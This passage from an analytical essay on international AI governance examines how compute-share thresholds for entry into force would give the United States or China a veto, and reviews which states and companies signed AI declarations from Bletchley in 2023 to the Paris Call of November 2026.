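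The waiting period has at least produced a working system to detect explosions. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are operating, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. Several of the states blocking the treaty help fund the system. China, Egypt, Israel, Russia and the United States had all paid their contributions in full at the end of 2023, Hiroshima for Peace found. An AI treaty could likewise set up a body to count chips before its limits took effect. However, instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from another country, but nobody can measure a training run from abroad with any precision. A state that stayed out of an AI treaty could therefore hide its runs far more easily than the United States or Russia could hide a large nuclear test.

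### An entry-into-force formula for AI

If an AI treaty copied the Kyoto formula, it would take effect once 55 states had ratified, provided that they hosted at least 55% of the world's measured AI compute. By the best available estimate, about 75% is in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. If the United States stayed out and all 192 other UN members ratified, they would reach only 25%, and the treaty would not take effect. If the United States and any 54 other states ratified, the treaty would take effect, even without China. The other 190 or so states could affect whether it did so only by supplying or withholding the few dozen ratifications needed.

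In general, if the treaty requires a share T of the world's compute, a state with share s can block it alone when

s > 1 − T.

At T = 55%, a state needs more than 45% to block, and only the United States has that much. China could block only if T exceeded 85%. The table assumes that at least 55 states are always willing to ratify.

| Further condition for entry into force | States that can block it alone | Can it start without China? |
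|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes |
| 55% of AI compute | United States | Yes |
| 87% of AI compute | United States, China | No |
| Ratification by the United States, China and the United Kingdom, by name | Each of the three | No |

With no further condition, the treaty could start with 190 members but cover no large training runs, so its start would mean very little. A threshold of 87% or a list of states that must join would make the start much more informative, as with the test ban. It would also give each government whose membership was needed the power to demand something in return, as Russia did.

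These stricter conditions would also make it safer for a frontier state to ratify early. The United States could ratify knowing that the cap would not apply to its companies until China had ratified too. It would give up little while China stayed out, so its ratification would be weak evidence of restraint until the treaty took effect. The behavior of American developers after that would be better evidence.

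The choice between a share and a list depends partly on how accurately compute can be measured. The American and Chinese shares of 75% and 15% are only rough estimates. The uncertainty hardly matters for the American veto at a 55% threshold, because the United States would lose it only if its true share were 45% or less. It matters a lot for China. If China's true share were 12%, the rest of the world would have 88%, and a treaty with an 87% threshold could start without China unless the treaty required its membership by name.

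A share can also change while governments are still deciding whether to join. Kyoto used shares of 1990 emissions, so every government knew them in advance, but Russia's still counted in full long after its emissions had fallen. Shares of AI compute change much faster than shares of emissions did. Suppose that after ten years the United States had 40%, China 30% and all other states 30%, and the treaty used current figures with a threshold of 55%. China and the other states would have 60% between them, so they could bring the treaty into force without the United States. If the United States stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without China, just as Kyoto could not take effect without Russia after the United States withdrew. If the treaty used the original figures instead, the United States would keep its veto despite having only 40% of the world's compute.

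The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone set demanding conditions for entry into force, but it let each state waive them and accept the obligations at once. Most of the region did so, and the treaty was in force among those states for decades before every condition had been met. In an AI treaty with the same option, states with no large data centres could waive the conditions without giving anything up, while the United States and China would have strong reason to wait for each other.

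## The record so far: who has signed and voted on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Nine states, including the United States, and the European Union signed on the first day. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, which is a much looser requirement than Kyoto's or the test ban's. Five governments without a large AI developer between them could therefore meet it. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it gives each party considerable freedom in how to apply it to private companies.

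Governments have agreed to other texts on AI, most of which require less than that. The table gives the number of states at launch unless otherwise noted.

| Instrument | What it involves | States | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Recognition of severe risks | 27 and the EU | Yes | No |
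| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | AI consistent with human rights, once a state has ratified | 9 and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Support for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 | No | Yes |
| UN vote on a scientific panel, February 2026 | Appointment of experts | 117 in favour, 2 against | Against | In favour |
| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation | 88 signatories | Yes | Yes |
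| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Membership of a new body in Shanghai | 29 (38 by November) | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Support for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution | 20 and the European Commission | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A common framework for evaluating models | 6 | No | No |

The Bletchley signatories promised to work together to monitor and reduce the risks of advanced models, according to Hirdaramani's *The UK's AI Safety Summit*. They recognised "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from loss of control, according to Computer Weekly, but accepted no limit on either. Six months later, ministers in Seoul agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped people outside governments to get chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe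 AI risks* does not list China as a signatory.

The 58 countries that signed in Paris in 2025 called for a "global dialogue" on AI governance and warned against concentrated markets, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes China, India and Japan. A year later the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* had earlier compared the panel to the UN's climate panel.

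The number of states in each row partly reflects whom the organisers invited. The British government invited a small group to Bletchley, whereas every UN member could vote on the panel. In July 2026 the UN held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that drew more states than the imaginary agency's 190. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members sat at the same table. States could attend without committing themselves to anything.

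### Delhi and the word "voluntary"

The Delhi Declaration, from an AI summit that India hosted, has more signatories than any other AI text signed by both the United States and China. According to press reports, the last dozen signatories, including the United States, signed only after the text had become known as voluntary and non-binding. If so, this looks like a simple test of whether states that a treaty would bind will join when joining requires nothing of them.

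The American signature in Delhi is weak evidence that a non-binding text is enough to get the United States to sign, because the Paris statement of 2025 was also non-binding and the United States refused to sign it. Something else must have differed between the two summits. The United States wanted India as a partner in Pax Silica, and it may also have preferred the wording in Delhi.

Even if the reported sequence is right, only 12 of the 88 signatories (about 14%) waited. The other 76 may have signed early because they knew from the text that it was voluntary, or because they had no large developers to worry about. Either way, the American signature doesn't show whether the United States would accept a limit, because the declaration set none.

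### The Shanghai organisation

China's main project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese official, said at the time that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

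Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the organisation's aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's report mentions no threshold, licence, inspection or duty on developers. A state that joined on these terms would mainly bear the fixed costs of membership.

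The benefits are easier to identify. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the "call of the Global South", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China has since said it will focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in poorer countries. For a government with few AI engineers, training courses and technical help could easily be worth more than the costs of joining, whatever it thought of restraining AI.

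The list of founders fits this explanation. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* names all 29. It was published by Supercar Blondie, an entertainment site, but its list matches the count of ten African and twelve Asian countries in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Of the 29, only China and Russia are among the 19 states with a known model above 10^23 FLOP, and only China has a developer estimated to be above 10^25. Malaysia, another founder, has much more at stake as a host of data centres than as a developer.

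Membership grew quickly. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The other 37 had therefore signed but not yet approved it, almost four months after the ceremony. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, Mchunu (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson presented the early approval as a sign of commitment and invited more countries to join. But China had proposed the organisation and would host it, so its approval was likely from the start.

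China's membership would be evidence of restraint only if the organisation later adopted rules that required Chinese companies to change their plans. The guidelines Ma described could become such rules, but they could also remain advice or describe what Chinese developers already do.

### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a much more demanding text on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists its three requests. The text asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region gain expertise. It also asks UN members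 to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

None of this binds the governments that signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency or testing regime and does not say where the thresholds would be. The thresholds would depend on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. This would cover small models that catch up with large ones, but a government could not tell from a compute figure whether its companies were near a threshold.

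Published counts of the first signatories differ slightly. The Finnish president's list has 22 leaders, who represent 20 states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), names the same countries. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the Dutch government published a version with 21 states the next day, so one more may have joined overnight. Neither account lists France, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan or India among the first signatories.

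The 20 states had little to lose from mandatory testing of the largest models. Only six of them (Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) have a known model above 10^23 FLOP. Only the Emirates are known to have passed 10^24, and none of the 20 is known to have passed 10^25. The four states estimated to be above that level (the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia) did not sign. If the proposed institution had set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the signatories would have been asking for tests that, on present evidence, only companies in other countries would have to pass.

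It is tempting to conclude that the four stayed away because the tests would cost them something. But four is a very small number. If somebody had drawn 20 states by lot from the UN's 193, the chance of missing all four would have been

(173 × 172 × 171 × 170) / (193 × 192 × 191 × 190) ≈ 64%.

Stubb and Støre did not choose states at random, and the United States, China and France attend most international meetings on AI, so the absence of those three is slightly stronger evidence than the calculation implies. It is still weak evidence about cost, especially as the list was only a day old and remained open.

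The signatories may well have wanted the restraint they asked for. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Like the states in Gilligan's model, a government can sincerely want the others to stop, and it gives up nothing by saying so.

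Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement in July and the September call. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and two months later put his name to the Finnish and Norwegian text. Governments did not have to choose between the two, and these three apparently saw no conflict. Between them, the first signatories of both texts number

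29 + 20 − 3 = 46 states,

and China is the only one of the 46 with a developer estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP.

### Companies that signed without their government

French President Emmanuel Macron himself proposed an international body in a speech during a visit by Pope Leo XIV, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej. On 9 November he brought governments and companies together for remote talks that produced the Paris Call, which refers approvingly to the September call. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

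Five of these six governments had already signed in September, so France is the only addition. Adding the six to the 20 signatures would count the other five twice and make support appear to have grown by almost a third. France is also the only one of the six with a developer estimated to have trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP.

Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have all trained models using more than 10^25 FLOP, so the signatories include American frontier developers even though the American government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did xAI, which trained the largest publicly known model.

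The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to keep a public repository. Developers promised to provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties.

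The strictest-sounding clause is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". How much this demands of a company depends on its own government, whose standards it must usually follow anyway. If the government has set none, the company has nothing to comply with. The promise to publish results goes further, because a developer might otherwise have kept embarrassing test results to itself.

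Several governments took part in the talks without signing. According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, the participants included Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Burnham offered the expertise of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Both governments were apparently willing to cooperate on testing.

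### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China account for nearly all of the world's estimated training compute, so those two governments could cover far more of it than the 46 states in the Shanghai and September lists. The Straits Times reported that senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety. Stubb and Støre launched their call the next day.

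After President Trump met President Xi later that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement confirmed the dialogue but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, but it would not require either government to stop a training run.

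The "minimum guardrails" that press reports from Shenzhen mentioned on 19 November are much less certain. They could matter more than any text in the table if they limit training or release, but would require no change from either government if they are principles both already follow. The phrase could mean either, so it should not count as a commitment until a published text shows what a developer would have to do differently.

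In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was welcome and may have made either country less likely to plan to hand that decision to an AI system in future, but neither was known to have such a plan at the time.

An agreement between just these two governments could restrain most of the largest training runs if it set a real limit.

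### Why the two largest developers' governments stay out

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025 or to support the UN panel in the vote on it. Signing the statement would not have stopped any training runs, and the panel's experts have no power over any company. So the simplest explanation for the American absences, that the texts would have required the United States to give something up, can't explain these two refusals.

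Rivalry with China explains part of the pattern. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes never brings long-term benefits, which Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* took as a reference to China, which signed the declaration. Nobody expected the United States to join an organisation that China had proposed and would host. But it signed alongside China at Bletchley and Delhi, and China had not signed the September call, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why the United States didn't sign that call.

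Distrust of the UN fits the vote on the panel and the September call for UN members to explore a new institution. It fits Paris less well, because the French government ran that summit. In a passage of its AI Action Plan that Transformer quotes, the Trump administration makes a broader complaint that too many international efforts have favoured "burdensome regulations" or "cultural agendas", or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. In Paris, Vance said, "I’m not here this morning to talk about AI safety," TVC News reported.

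The change of president may explain the US signing record better than anything in the texts. The United States signed all three instruments in the table that date from Biden's term, but only one of the six since. The table omits two texts that the Trump administration supported, each from a smaller group. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders pledged closer coordination on frontier AI, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, and in November the United States led the San Francisco Declaration. With these included, the United States has backed three of eight since Biden's term. China belongs to neither group, and neither text limits what an American company may train.

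Because the United States refuses cheap texts so often, its refusal of a costly one is not very informative. Suppose it turns down 50% of the texts that would cost it nothing and 90% of those that would cost it a lot. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a text is costly by only

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

If the United States had refused only perhaps 5% of the texts that demanded little of it, a refusal would multiply the odds that a text would have restrained it by 18. These percentages are invented, and the record is too short to estimate the real ones. But when a government stays out for many reasons, observers can learn little from its refusals about which texts would have restrained it.

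China's absence from the September call is harder to explain by a general objection to UN work on AI, because China voted for the UN panel. It may have preferred its own organisation in Shanghai, or it may not have wanted to commit itself three days before Xi was due to meet Trump. It may also have disliked giving outside evaluators deep access to Chinese models. Only this last reason would make its absence evidence that joining a treaty has a cost, and we can't tell from the list of signatories which reason mattered.

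A government may even refuse to sign a text because it is too weak. When the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, a spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. The British government agreed with much of the text. It may have had other motives, such as staying close to Washington, but nothing in the declaration would have placed a heavy burden on the country.

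American policy has given other governments a stronger reason to seek agreements. In June 2026 Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, and G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for chosen countries or companies, as Japan Today reported. If the United States offered this access to states that joined an AI agreement, a state without a frontier lab might accept many conditions to get it, as it might to get chips under Belfield's agreement.
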